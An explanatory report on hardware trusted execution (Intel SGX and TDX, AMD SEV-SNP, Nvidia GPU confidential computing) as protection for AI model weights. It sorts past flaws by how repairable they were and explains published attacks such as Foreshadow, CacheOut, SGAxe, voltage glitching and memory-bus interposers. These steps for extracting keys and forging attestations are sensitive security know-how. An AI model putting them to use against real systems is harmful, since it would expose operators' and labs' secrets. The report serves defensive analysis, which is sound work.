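# Trusted execution flaws that needed new chips to fix, and how fast GPU flaws could be repaired

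## What trusted execution protects and who must be kept out

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is hardware that isolates code and data from the machine's operator, its operating system and its hypervisor (the program that divides one physical server into several virtual machines). Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell processors with this feature, and cloud companies rent them out under the name "confidential computing". There is no single agreed definition of a TEE. *SoK* (Schneider, Masti and colleagues, 2022), a survey of TEE designs, compares them by four protections that most offer at least in part: a launch that an outsider can verify, isolation while the program runs, secure access to devices such as graphics cards, and storage that only authorised programs can open.

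Ordinary encryption protects a file on a disk or on its way across a network, but not while a processor is working on the contents. An AI model is exposed in this way for as long as it is in service. A model's weights are the numbers that training produced, and anyone with a copy of them and the model's design can run the model. Answering a prompt means doing arithmetic with the weights, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that this requires full access to their values. Techniques for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them too immature for the scale and speed that AI needs. On a GPU, the weights must end up in plaintext in the GPU's own memory (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2026).

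Whoever controls the machine can normally copy the model, and that is often someone other than the lab that trained it. Labs rent servers from cloud companies, and some also place models in their customers' data centres. Nvidia has published a reference design for the second arrangement, in which the customer keeps its data in-house and the lab keeps the weights hidden from the customer. Dell and SpaceXAI already protect proprietary weights this way on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, according to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*. Even if the machine's operator is honest, an intruder who takes over its administrator accounts gains the same powers.

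### Enclaves and confidential virtual machines

The two main kinds of trusted execution environment (TEE) differ in how much they protect. An enclave is a protected region inside one program, and the standard example is Intel SGX (Software Guard Extensions). A confidential virtual machine is a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, that the hardware shields from its host. Examples are AMD SEV (Secure Encrypted Virtualization), its later version SEV-SNP, and Intel TDX (Trust Domain Extensions).

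The choice between SGX and TDX affects the size of the trusted computing base (TCB), which is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold. SGX lets a developer put very little code inside the enclave. Kisand and Randmets (2025) observe in *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX* that a TDX machine will more likely contain a Linux kernel and many ordinary programs, so its TCB is much larger and harder to audit. In either case, the TCB includes the hardware vendor. Outsiders cannot inspect the inside of an Intel processor, so a user has to assume that Intel is honest and has left no back door.

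The TCB for AI work spans two chips. Nvidia's GPU confidential computing, which arrived with the Hopper generation, requires a confidential virtual machine on an AMD or Intel processor and extends that machine's protected area to the GPU. The virtual machine holds the sensitive code and data before they go to the GPU, and it has full rights to configure the GPU. Gu and colleagues conclude that any compromise of the virtual machine undermines the GPU's protection too. A new CPU flaw can therefore expose a model on a GPU that has no flaw of its own. The history of CPU flaws is also the best available precedent for how a GPU flaw might play out.

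### The processor inside the processor

Customers need evidence that the machine can be trusted, and software under the operator's control cannot provide it. AMD and Nvidia chips therefore include small security processors, separate from the cores that run customers' programs. These processors run firmware signed by the manufacturer.

AMD's version, the AMD Secure Processor, sets up confidential virtual machines, records what went into them and signs statements about them. Nvidia's H100 GPU divides similar work among several small controllers. The Foundation Security Processor starts early and checks the signatures on firmware that loads after it. The GPU System Processor manages the GPU and agrees encryption keys with the driver in the virtual machine. A controller named SEC2 has sole access to an identity key that Nvidia burns into each chip at manufacture, and it appears to produce the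 GPU's signed statements. Nvidia has not documented the exact division of labour. Gu and colleagues inferred it from patents and from intercepted traffic between the driver and the chip, and an Nvidia conference talk had credited some of the same jobs to the Foundation Security Processor.

A flaw in a security processor is worse than a flaw in most other parts, because every claim about the rest of the machine depends on that processor. How bad the flaw is in practice depends on whether the vendor can change the faulty part after selling the chip.

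### One session, from launch to use

Suppose a lab wants to run its model on a customer's server. Before the session, the lab encrypts the weights and builds the software image that will run them. It also puts the decryption key in a key management service, with a policy stating which machines may receive the key. The session then goes as follows.

1. Launch. The operator starts a confidential virtual machine from the lab's image and assigns a GPU to it. On AMD hardware the starting image is unencrypted, so it must contain no secrets. The operator does this work without being trusted to do it honestly, and the next steps exist to catch a substituted or altered image.

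2. Measurement. The security processor computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the starting memory. In SEV-SNP, as AMD (2020) describes it, the fingerprint covers the contents of each page and also where in memory the page sits. Changing a single byte of the image changes the fingerprint.

3. Attestation. An attestation is a signed statement from the chip saying what it is, what software it runs and how well patched it is. The lab's verifier first sends a fresh random number. Software in the virtual machine then collects signed evidence from the CPU and the GPU and binds it to that number, so that nobody can replay an old answer. The evidence can also vouch for a public key that the virtual machine has just made for itself.

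4. Key release. The verifier compares the evidence with the values the lab has approved. It rejects unexpected firmware, an unexpected fingerprint, switched-off security features and revoked credentials, according to Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the model key so that only this virtual machine can open it. The operator's network carries the message, but the operator cannot read it.

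5. Use. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside its protected memory, encrypts them again for the trip to the GPU, and sends them over. The GPU decrypts them into its own memory and the model starts answering requests. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, add that the keys protecting the virtual machine's and the GPU's memory disappear when the operator shuts down the one or resets the other.

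The lab's main control over its weights is at step 4. Until then the operator has only encrypted weights, but afterwards the decrypted weights are on the operator's premises, and only the hardware keeps the operator from reading them. SEV-SNP lets a virtual machine request a new attestation report at any time, so a lab can check again later, but a failed check does not by itself remove weights that are already loaded.

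The sequence also depends on the chip's signing key staying secret. An attacker who extracts that key can sign a false statement that an unprotected machine is protected, and a verifier that accepts the statement will send the model key to that machine.

### The standard attacker

TEE vendors design against an attacker who already controls nearly all the software on the machine. Under SEV-SNP, AMD assumes that the hypervisor, the device drivers, the other virtual machines and the BIOS (the firmware that starts the computer) are malicious and may be working together. Nvidia's GPU protection assumes the same attacker with additional powers, which Gu and colleagues list as recording and altering the traffic between CPU and GPU, loading different firmware onto the GPU, and moving the GPU from one virtual machine to another. Below, "standard attacker" means this attacker, who has full control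 of the operating system and hypervisor, and usually of the BIOS, but uses no tools on the hardware.

The standard attacker can always switch the machine off, and no vendor promises to prevent this. A TEE is meant to keep the weights secret, while the operator remains responsible for keeping the service running.

Schneider and colleagues distinguish physical attackers who tap the connections between chips from those who open the chip itself, and they found no TEE design that defends against the latter. Vendors differ on whether they protect against tapping, which takes an interposer, a small circuit placed between the processor and a memory module to observe or alter the traffic. Nertney and Mandakolathur give protection against interposers on the memory and PCIe connections as one of Nvidia's goals (PCIe is the link between CPU and GPU). But Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*, written for the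 reference design, lists "physical attack" among the things the system does not protect against. The virtual machine's memory belongs to the CPU, so its protection comes from AMD or Intel. AMD covers the theft of memory chips for later analysis, but excludes tampering with the memory connection while the virtual machine is running.

Researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech have shown that attackers can exploit the gap. Their attack, TEE.fail, uses an interposer on current DDR5 server memory to extract secret keys, including attestation keys, from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP machines. SecurityWeek reported that an attacker with the attestation keys can undermine Nvidia's GPU guarantees and run AI workloads with no TEE protection. This is the false-statement problem described above, and it doesn't require breaking the GPU itself.

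Many deployments assume that nobody will physically attack the hardware. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential workloads across many servers, assumes that the cloud company might attack through the hypervisor it operates but will not probe its own hardware. That assumption is defensible for a large cloud provider with guarded buildings and a reputation to lose, but much weaker when the model sits in a customer's own server room, which is the case Nvidia's reference design is for. Ruling out physical attack by assumption also falls short of the advice for the most dangerous models. A RAND report on securing weights, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise, strongly recommends confidential computing for its top two security levels and requires that the TEE include protections against physical attacks.

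### Traces that secrets leave behind

The standard attacker cannot read protected memory directly but can share a processor with the program that uses it. A cache is a small, fast memory on the chip that holds recently used data. Reading from it takes less time than reading from main memory, so a program that times its own reads can work out which parts of the cache another program has just used. Speculative execution makes this more dangerous. A processor saves time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but the data those instructions fetched stays in the cache. An attacker who can influence the guess may get the processor to read a secret and then access a memory location that depends on the secret's value, before the results are discarded. Timing the cache afterwards reveals the location, and so the secret.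 Encrypting main memory does not prevent this, because the data is unencrypted in the processor's registers and caches. SGX also exposes which memory locations an enclave uses, and Kisand and Randmets note that many attacks combine that weakness with speculative execution.

Such leaks are often slow, which protects large secrets better than small ones. At a hypothetical rate of one kilobyte per second, a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take about 32 years to leak, while the 32-byte key that decrypts it would take a fraction of a second. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker can already reach the storage holding the encrypted weights, and such an attacker needs only the key to obtain the model.

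Schneider and colleagues found that most commercial vendors leave side channels, the general name for leaks of this kind, out of what they promise. These vendors advise programmers to write sensitive code so that its timing and memory use do not depend on secrets. Vendors have still repaired some of these leaks. For example, Intel fixed many of the speculative-execution flaws in SGX by updating microcode, the vendor-signed low-level code inside the CPU.

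### If a flaw is announced tomorrow

Suppose, then, that a researcher announces a hole in this hardware tomorrow. How long until the weights are safe again?

The useful measure of repair speed is remediation time, the time from a flaw's report to the vendor until the machines holding the secret no longer have the flaw. It includes more than the wait for the vendor's patch. The vendor has to produce a fix, which is possible only if an update can reach the flaw. The operator, whom the lab does not trust, has to install it. The lab then has to change its release policy so that unpatched machines no longer receive the key. Every day matters because a lab can replace a leaked password or key in minutes but cannot take back a copied model.

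Vendors choose not to fix some flaws. Researchers showed that someone with access to a server's motherboard could compromise AMD's SEV-SNP. AMD replied in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that it planned no mitigation because the attack was outside the product's published threat model, which states which attacks the product is meant to resist. A lab with model weights on such a server would have had to improve the building's security or move the model elsewhere.

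## Finding the layer a flaw sits in

Whether a vendor can repair chips it has already sold depends mostly on which layer of the product contains the flaw. From easiest to hardest to change, the layers are settings, driver and host software, signed firmware, microcode, the boot ROM and root keys, the circuits, and the overall design. Updates can change the first four. The boot ROM, the root keys and the circuits are permanent parts of the chip, and correcting a design mistake usually requires a new product.

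The fix does not have to be in the same layer as the flaw. A vendor that cannot rewrite a boot ROM may still be able to block the known attacks on it with new firmware. That can protect a machine for years, but the flaw is still there, and someone may find another way to exploit it.

### Settings, host software and signed firmware

The server's manufacturer locks some settings in the factory, and the operator controls others through the BIOS. Changing a setting is quick but often means losing a feature. The Plundervolt attack caused errors by lowering the processor's voltage, and Intel stopped it by blocking software's access to the voltage controls. A hostile operator can change an unlocked setting back, so a lab should rely on a setting only if the chip's attestation covers it.

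Fixes to drivers and operating systems come from whoever writes that software, and installing them usually requires no more than a restart. For example, *AMD Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), by the server maker Thomas-Krenn, lists an operating-system update as the remedy for one flaw in AMD's EPYC 7002 processors. A TEE is normally meant to protect against an attacker who controls the host's operating system, so a fix there may stop other customers on the machine from exploiting a flaw, but not the operator. A fix inside the confidential virtual machine is more dependable, because the lab builds that software itself and can verify it at launch.

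The chip rejects firmware without a valid signature, which only the vendor can produce. AMD sends its firmware to server makers, who build it into BIOS updates for operators to install. Shen and Qin note in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) that AMD also has a way to load new SEV firmware into a running machine without a reboot.

AMD has used firmware to fix even a flaw that it considers outside its threat model. Researchers reported a way to run their own code on the AMD Secure Processor, given physical access. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) lists fixes for the main server lines from November and December 2025, and for the last embedded product from April 2026. AMD did not publish the advisory until August. On the EPYC 7003 line, the fix did not raise the boot loader's version number, so a lab has to check a separate status bit that AMD specifies to tell whether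 a machine has been repaired.

### What a microcode update can reach

Microcode breaks complex processor instructions into simpler internal steps. The original microcode is in read-only memory on the chip, so an update has to override it. Koppe, Kollenda and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode*, worked out how updates do this on AMD's K8 and K10 processors, which date from 2003 to 2013 and lack strong cryptographic protection for their updates.

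1. Early in the boot process, the BIOS or the operating system puts the update in main memory and gives the processor its address.
2. The processor checks the update and copies it into a small on-chip memory called patch RAM. Current Intel and AMD chips also check the vendor's signature.
3. The processor fills a set of match registers with addresses from the update. Each address marks a point in the original microcode.
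4. When the processor reaches one of those points, it jumps to the replacement code in patch RAM. That code might check an instruction's inputs and then return to the original microcode.

Patch RAM loses its contents whenever the processor resets, so the machine must reload the update at every boot. Because the operator could leave the update out, SEV-SNP includes the microcode's security version number, a counter that AMD raises with security updates, in its attestation. A lab can use this number to refuse old versions.

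Space is one limit on what an update can do. Kollenda, Koppe and colleagues (2018), in *An Exploratory Analysis of Microcode as a Building Block for System Defenses*, found that the K8's patch RAM holds 32 groups of three micro-instructions. The original microcode has 3,840 such groups. The K8 update format also has only eight match registers. Newer chips may have more room, but vendors keep the details secret.

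A more basic limit is that many instructions do not use the microcode ROM, so a match register cannot intercept them. On these AMD chips, fixed circuits decode common operations such as arithmetic, because that is faster. Where an update can intercept an instruction, the added checks can slow it down. The update mechanism can also be faulty, as it was on AMD's K7.

Microcode can still do much to mitigate flaws in fixed circuits. Intel used it against Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks on speculative execution. Kollenda and colleagues found that microcode can also turn processor features on and off, so a vendor may be able to disable or restrict a faulty part that it cannot rewrite.

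### Flaws in the boot ROM

The boot ROM is the first code a chip runs, and it is fixed at manufacture. One of its main jobs is to check the signature on the code that runs next. A flaw in the boot ROM can take effect before any update has loaded. In the cases below, the outcome depended on whether the vendor had another means of control.

Nvidia has had one such flaw, in the Tegra X1, the chip in the Nintendo Switch games console. The boot ROM's USB recovery mode accepted more data than it had room for, so an attacker with access to the USB port could run unauthorised code. NVD's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail*, the flaw's entry in a US government database, lists some Tegra processors released before 2016 as affected. (A CVE number is a public identifier for a flaw.) The attack also exposed secrets stored in the chip's fuses, which are tiny switches that the manufacturer sets permanently.

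Nvidia had provided a way to patch this ROM, but only in the factory. Small corrections called ipatches go into the chip's fuses, and the manufacturer then sets a final fuse that blocks further changes. Temkin, who reported the flaw in *Vulnerability Disclosure* (2018), therefore had no fix for devices already in use, but suggested new ipatches for new ones. The flaw became public in April 2018. By July, a Switch hacker had reported new consoles that resisted the attack, according to Engadget's *Nintendo reportedly closes 'unpatchable' flaw in new Switch units* (2018). These appeared before the console with a revised chip, codenamed Mariko, went on sale. According to TechRadar's *Nintendo Switch hardware patch reportedly found in brand new units*, nearly 20 million older consoles were still open to attack.

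Other companies had built the same chip into their own products, and one of them, Cisco, repaired the flaw without new hardware. In June 2018 it released software that permanently disables recovery mode on its affected devices, even if the owner later reinstalls older software (Cisco, 2018). The faulty code stays in the ROM, but attackers can no longer reach it because recovery mode won't start, which also means owners can't use that mode.

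Intel's case, CVE-2019-0090, was in the Converged Security and Management Engine, a small processor that starts and checks other parts of the chipset. After a reset, the engine's memory protection stayed off for several hundred microseconds until the ROM turned it on. Intel (2020) explains in a white paper that another component on the chipset could read or alter the engine's memory during that time. An attacker might then take control of the ROM's execution and obtain the keys that identify the chip. Most of SGX did not depend on this engine, so the flaw did not break SGX as a whole.

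This ROM had no patching mechanism, so Intel worked around the flaw with firmware. On one chipset family, new firmware closes the internal connection before the engine sleeps or resets, and reopens it once the protection is on. On two others, Intel disabled a USB debugging feature. But someone with physical access can undo such repairs by reinstalling old firmware, unless the hardware prevents it. Four of the eight chipset families Intel listed had no hardware protection against this.

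*Unfixable vulnerability in Intel chipsets threatens users and content rightsholders*, by the security company Positive Technologies, is bleaker than Intel's white paper. The company found the flaw independently, after an Intel partner had reported it. Both accounts can be right, because Intel's firmware blocks the known attacks but the flaw remains in the ROM. The permanent repair was to make chipsets whose memory protection is on from the start.

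### When a root key gets out

A root key is a secret placed in a chip at manufacture, which the chip uses to derive its attestation and encryption keys. Leaking it is worse than most other failures because an update cannot make the key secret again.

AMD designed SEV-SNP so that an attacker who breaks old firmware does not obtain the keys of newer firmware. For firmware with security version number *v*, the chip hashes its root secret 255 − *v* times, using a function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. Version 10 firmware receives the secret after 245 hashes, and version 11 after 244. Anyone with version 11's secret can compute version 10's by hashing once more, but someone with only version 10's secret cannot compute version 11's. The chip repeats the process for the other components whose versions appear in the attestation and makes its signing key from the result.

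This scheme limited the damage from a boot ROM flaw in AMD's third-generation EPYC processors, known as Milan. The ROM checked the signature on encrypted firmware but not the result of decrypting it, so an attacker who tampered with the decryption key could make the chip run different code. In 2021 AMD stopped distributing encrypted firmware for Milan and raised the version number. An attacker could still install the old firmware and exploit the ROM, but would get only the old version's signing key. Some Threadripper PRO workstation processors have the same ROM without the versioned keys. For those, the only measure AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* recommends is protecting the memory chip that stores the firmware.

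The versioned keys don't help once an attacker has the root secret. Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, obtained it from a Milan processor by briefly lowering the voltage to the security processor. If timed correctly, the voltage drop makes the ROM accept the attacker's public key in place of AMD's. The attacker can then load firmware labelled version 255, for which the chip does no hashing. The glitch itself worked on Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3, all the AMD designs that then supported SEV, and the equipment cost about $42.

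AMD played the attack down because it requires physical access to a server. One of the researchers, Robert Buhren, replied that any EPYC processor would do, according to TechRadar's *Researchers contradict AMD claims that SEV keys can't be extracted remotely*. His objection is strong because an attacker can buy a processor, extract its key at home and use the key to sign false statements about a machine elsewhere, even one in a guarded data centre. Buhren and Krachenfels proposed remedies for future chips, including circuits that detect voltage changes. Nvidia holds a patent on this subject. They also suggested deriving keys from the firmware's contents instead of its version number. An attacker's own firmware would then produce useless keys, but so would any harmless update until AMD issued new credentials for it.

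In 2026 Shen and Qin extracted the root secret from Milan without touching the hardware. They first used the old ROM flaw to run code on the security processor. AMD had blocked later code from reading the fuses that hold the secret but not from writing to fuses, and being able to write was enough for them to recover the secret, as the standard attacker could too.

AMD told the researchers that it saw no need to act because the attack depends on a previously disclosed flaw. Its public notice describes the ROM attack as a legacy problem that is impossible on firmware released since the 2021 fix. That is true of a machine running the newer firmware, but Milan's ROM cannot block the older version, and an attacker with the root secret can forge a report for any version, even one AMD has not yet released. So a lab cannot solve the problem by requiring a higher version number, and the safest course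 is to stop releasing model keys to Milan machines. In Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips, AMD added a check on the decrypted firmware that prevents the attack's first step.

In spring 2026, a researcher affiliated with Positive Technologies announced the extraction of a "Global Wrapping Key" from a machine with a chip from Intel's Gemini Lake, a processor line sold under the Pentium and Celeron names. The key decrypts each device's own SGX key. Intel (2026) replied in April that the researcher had physical access to test machines that lacked current patches and proper factory settings. It said the issue affects only Gemini Lake and its refresh, and that TDX is safe.

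Intel's remedies were to complete the factory lockdown, install earlier patches and update the information its attestation service gives about these chips. None of these steps replaces the extracted key. If many chips share that key, as the word "global" suggests, one extraction weakens all of them, though an attacker would presumably still need the encrypted device key from each chip.

The white paper on Intel's management engine shows why issuing new keys may not help after such a loss. Intel can normally issue a new attestation key that only repaired firmware can receive. It identifies that firmware by another key, which the boot ROM derives from the chip's root key. Intel concedes that this procedure is no longer secure if an attacker has compromised the ROM.

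### Signature algorithms fixed in ROM

A boot ROM can also become unsafe without containing a mistake. AMD's security processors use the RSA algorithm to check firmware signatures, and their ROM contains hashes of the public keys it will accept. An attacker who found a way to break RSA could sign firmware that the chip would accept as AMD's. AMD could release firmware that uses a better algorithm, but the ROM would still check the first stage with RSA and accept the attacker's version.

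A leaked signing key would be easier to deal with than a broken algorithm. Milan's fuses include bits for revoking public keys, so AMD may be able to make a chip reject one key and use another. Switching keys would not help if every RSA key were unsafe. The repair also depends on whether the faulty check is in permanent hardware. Researchers found weak cryptography in how AMD chips authenticate microcode, a flaw called EntrySign, and AMD mitigated it with updates.

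AMD's attestation reports use elliptic-curve signatures, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge, as it could RSA signatures. On the Zen 3 chips that Buhren and Krachenfels examined, updatable firmware creates the attestation key, so AMD could in principle change the signature algorithm on existing machines. Doing so would not change the ROM's check on the firmware.

Intel has begun to replace the vulnerable algorithms in new chips. In its yearly security report, Intel (2026) says it introduced quantum-resistant checks on microcode in Core Ultra client processors in 2023 and in Xeon 6 servers in 2024. It describes the change to quantum-resistant firmware signatures as nearly complete and promises quantum-resistant algorithms throughout all new platforms by 2030. These changes apply to new product lines, so an update is unlikely to bring the same protection to older processors.

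### Circuits and overall design

Updates cannot change a chip's circuits, so if microcode or firmware cannot contain a flaw, the owner needs immune silicon, meaning chips that lack the flaw even without a patch. These may come as a new stepping (a revised version of the same chip design) or only with the next generation. Intel first relied on microcode against Foreshadow, an attack that read data out of SGX enclaves, and then removed the flaw in later processors.

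Product names don't reliably show which chips are immune. Intel's LBG server chipset has the management-engine flaw, but the revised LBG-R does not. On Gemini Lake, however, Intel lists both steppings as potentially affected by the key extraction. A lab therefore has to check the exact model and stepping rather than assume that a revision fixed the flaw.

The overall design is the hardest layer to repair, because every part may be working as the vendor intended. For example, memory encryption without freshness, a guarantee that each read returns the latest value, lets an attacker put old data back. Adding that guarantee requires new hardware and reduces speed somewhat. A vendor may also decline to fix an attack it considers out of scope, as AMD did with TEE.fail, the attack described in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

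### Placing a new advisory

Some advisories make it easy to see which layer a fix is in. AMD (2026), a May 2026 notice on EPYC processors, has separate columns for platform firmware, microcode and SEV firmware, and another for the values a lab should require in attestation. For the flaw CVE-2025-61971 on Milan, the platform firmware column lists a new package and the microcode column is marked not applicable. Thomas-Krenn's summary adds the minimum SEV-SNP version number that a repaired machine should report.

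Readers also need to check the description of the flaw, because a firmware fix may only work around a fault in the ROM. The phrase "No fix planned", which AMD (2026) uses for one flaw in its older Athlon 3000 desktop chips, is also ambiguous, because the vendor may have decided against a repair that is technically possible. If an advisory fits several rows of the table below, the lowest matching row is the safest guide to how long the problem could last.

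| What the advisory describes | Layer | Who can change it on a sold machine | Likely cost | What a lab should check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A BIOS option, debug port or factory lock | Settings | Server maker or operator | Loss of a feature | Whether attestation covers the setting |
| An operating-system or driver update | Driver and host software | Software vendor, then operator or lab | A restart | Whether the fix is inside the lab's virtual machine |
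| A new BIOS package or security-processor firmware | Signed firmware | Chip vendor, then server maker and operator | Usually a reboot | Minimum version number or status bit |
| A microcode revision | Microcode | Chip vendor, then operator | Some speed, sometimes a feature | Microcode version in the attestation |
| A fault in the boot ROM, recovery mode or reset sequence | Boot ROM | Nobody, though firmware may block known attacks | Sometimes a feature | Whether old firmware still runs, and what keys it exposes |
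| An extracted root secret or a shared hardware key | Root keys | Nobody | New chips | Which chips to refuse altogether |
| A leak or fault in fixed circuits | Circuits | Nobody, though microcode may restrict the faulty part | Speed, or new chips | First immune stepping or generation |
| A missing guarantee, or an attack "out of scope" | Overall design | Nobody | A new product, or stronger physical security | The vendor's threat model |

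## Intel SGX data leaks: microcode first, new cores later

Intel SGX has the fullest public record of flaws in a processor's circuits. In the cases below, data leaked from enclaves through parts of the core that no update can rewrite. Intel contained most of the leaks with microcode and removed them in later cores, so customers rarely had to wait for a new chip to get some protection. But the protection was sometimes partial or slow, and enclave developers had to make one of the fixes themselves.

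### How Foreshadow read an enclave

Before 2018, attacks on SGX exploited weaknesses in the code of particular enclaves. *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2019) explains how the Foreshadow attack could read an enclave with flawless code, even while the enclave was idle.

The attack depends on how a processor finds data. Programs use virtual addresses, and the operating system keeps page tables that translate them into physical ones. Each entry covers a page of 4 kilobytes and has a "present" bit, which marks whether the translation is valid. Under SGX, the operating system still controls the page tables, even though the design treats it as untrusted. If outside software tries to read an enclave's page, the processor normally returns a dummy value.

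The dummy value had protected SGX from Meltdown, an earlier attack that reads forbidden data in the moment before the processor reports an error. A read that returns a dummy value causes no error, so there is no such moment. Foreshadow recreated that moment in four steps.

1. The attacker gets the secret into the L1 cache, the small memory closest to the core, where enclave data is unencrypted. SGX relies on the operating system to move enclave pages out when protected memory runs short and to bring them back later. When a page comes back, the processor decrypts it and leaves all of it in the L1 cache.

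2. The attacker marks the page as not present. The processor checks the page table before it applies SGX's dummy-value rule, so reading the page now causes an error.

3. The attacker reads the page anyway. Before the processor reports the error, it builds a physical address from the invalid entry and looks for that address in the L1 cache. If the data is there, the processor passes it to the instructions it is already running ahead of time.

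4. Those instructions use the secret byte, a number from 0 to 255, to choose one of 256 slots in the attacker's own memory and load it into the cache. That slot is still in the cache after the processor discards their results, so timing a read of each slot reveals the byte.

Repeating these steps reveals more of the enclave. An attacker who controls the operating system can also pause the enclave at a chosen moment and copy its entire memory and registers.

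Van Bulck and colleagues then attacked the quoting enclave, a small Intel enclave that signs attestations. A machine keeps its attestation key on disk, encrypted with a "sealing key" that only the quoting enclave can obtain from the processor. The researchers used Foreshadow to read the sealing key, decrypted the attestation key and signed false attestations, which Intel's attestation service accepted. The attack succeeded even though Intel's specialists had written the quoting enclave to erase sensitive data as soon as possible.

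### Flushing the cache, and the gap that remained

Intel could not change the circuits that passed on the data, so its microcode update reduces the data available to leak by clearing the L1 cache when the processor enters or leaves an enclave. According to Intel, this protection does not depend on changes to the operating system's page tables or the hypervisor, both of which the standard SGX attacker is assumed to control. Two related flaws, which exposed operating systems and virtual machines outside SGX, also needed software updates. The microcode update also raised the security version number and gave each machine new sealing and attestation keys.

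The flush did not fully protect machines with hyper-threading, a feature that lets one core run two threads at once. Both threads share the L1 cache, so an attacker on one could read the data of an enclave running on the other before the flush took place. Intel's solution was to turn hyper-threading off, which fully closes the leak for SGX but can noticeably slow the machine.

The operator controls whether hyper-threading is on, so Intel added that setting to the attestation. A lab can refuse to send its model key to a machine with hyper-threading on. The setting also affects the keys that enclaves use for storage, so if an enclave encrypts data with hyper-threading off and the operator later turns it back on, the machine cannot decrypt that data.

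*Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) reported that the attack affected all Core processors with SGX at the time, which were from the Skylake and Kaby Lake generations. Intel's Atom chips with SGX were safe. Many older processors were not exposed to the SGX attack because they lacked SGX, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Intel processors are vulnerable to a speculative execution side-channel attack* (2018).

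The best evidence that later chips are immune is Intel's *Affected Processors*, a table that gives the remedy for each flaw on each supported stepping. It lists Whiskey Lake, a laptop processor from Intel's 8th Core generation, as unaffected by Foreshadow. On the desktop, the fix arrived partway through the Coffee Lake S line. An earlier edition of the table lists stepping B as needing microcode and software fixes for Foreshadow, and stepping C as unaffected.

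### CacheOut: leaks from patched and "immune" chips

After Foreshadow, researchers found that data also leaked from small buffers inside the core. Intel calls these attacks Microarchitectural Data Sampling, or MDS. The buffers include the line fill buffers, which hold data on its way into the L1 cache. Intel's microcode let the operating system overwrite the affected buffers whenever the processor switched between programs that should not see each other's data. Intel also built protection against MDS into some Whiskey Lake chips, but did not document how it worked.

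van Schaik, Minkin and colleagues (2020), in *CacheOut*, showed that neither measure was enough. They discovered an undocumented path by which data leaving the L1 cache sometimes passed through the line fill buffers. Overwriting the buffers did not clear the cache. An attacker could wait for the overwrite to finish, fill the cache with other data to push the victim's data out, and then read it as it passed through the clean buffers.

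CacheOut also let attackers choose which of the victim's data to push out of the cache by choosing which part of the cache to fill. Earlier MDS attacks could read only what happened to be passing through a buffer. CacheOut worked best with hyper-threading, and turning that off made the attack harder but did not prevent it.

On Whiskey Lake, the new circuits blocked both Foreshadow's direct read from the L1 cache and the original reads from the buffers. CacheOut bypassed them using Intel's Transactional Synchronization Extensions (TSX), which let a program group several memory operations and cancel them together. Cancelling a group could expose the buffers' contents. Intel knew about this leak and had issued microcode that let operating systems turn TSX off. That helps ordinary users, but SGX has to withstand a hostile operating system, which can turn TSX back on.

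Intel had also stopped TSX from running alongside an enclave on the same core. But the attacker could wait until the enclave had finished, enable TSX and push out the data it had left in the cache. Van Schaik and colleagues think this worked because the processor did not flush the L1 cache after the enclave finished. That flush was Intel's remedy for Foreshadow on older chips. Whiskey Lake was immune to Foreshadow and presumably no longer needed the flush, so the permanent fix for Foreshadow may have removed a precaution that would have hindered this attack.

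To measure the leak, the researchers put a small picture of the Mona Lisa in an enclave on a fully updated Whiskey Lake machine. Over five runs, they recovered 71% of the image data at an average of about 25 bytes per second. At that speed, a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take about 1,300 years to leak. But extracting a 16-byte sealing key took only about a minute and a half, plus five seconds of guessing to settle the uncertain bytes. In a test without SGX, they also attacked a small neural network running in another virtual machine and found 99.9% of its weights in the recovered data after about six minutes.

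Intel eventually fixed the newly found leak with microcode that adjusted the processor's internal timing. Van Schaik and colleagues reported that preview versions stopped the attack. They could not get CacheOut to work without TSX, so chips without usable TSX were safe from the attack as they demonstrated it.

Intel's table confirms that the supposedly immune chips needed this update. It lists two Whiskey Lake steppings separately, and both need microcode against CacheOut. Stepping B is immune to Foreshadow but not to MDS, while stepping C, like the researchers' machine, is immune to both.

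In the next generation, Comet Lake, Intel lists the desktop versions and the U62 laptop version as unaffected by CacheOut, but the U42 laptop version shares an entry with Whiskey Lake's stepping C and needs the microcode. Ice Lake, a newer core design, is unaffected in both laptop and server versions.

### SGAxe and forged attestations

Van Schaik and colleagues did not extract a real attestation key in their Whiskey Lake tests. A separate flaw in the chips' built-in graphics prevented them from getting the trusted SGX status they needed to receive production keys. The researchers therefore compiled Intel's quoting enclave themselves and extracted its test keys.

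The researchers completed the attack, called SGAxe, on a desktop computer with a Coffee Lake Refresh processor and a separate graphics card. The machine had all of Intel's updates, and Intel's attestation service reported it as trustworthy. SGAxe extracted the private attestation key from the genuine quoting enclave, and Intel's service accepted statements the researchers signed with it. On the *CacheOut* website, van Schaik, Minkin and colleagues offered a Twitter bot that would sign an attestation for anyone who asked, including people without an SGX machine.

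By then Intel had long since revoked the keys stolen with Foreshadow. That repair had worked, but it couldn't protect the replacement keys from a new leak, so Intel again had to fix the processor and then invalidate the old attestation keys.

Stealing an attestation key does more damage than stealing most other secrets, such as a decryption key that unlocks only one model. The attacker can impersonate any enclave, collect secrets from every customer who is fooled, and return false results, all without knowing how the enclave works.

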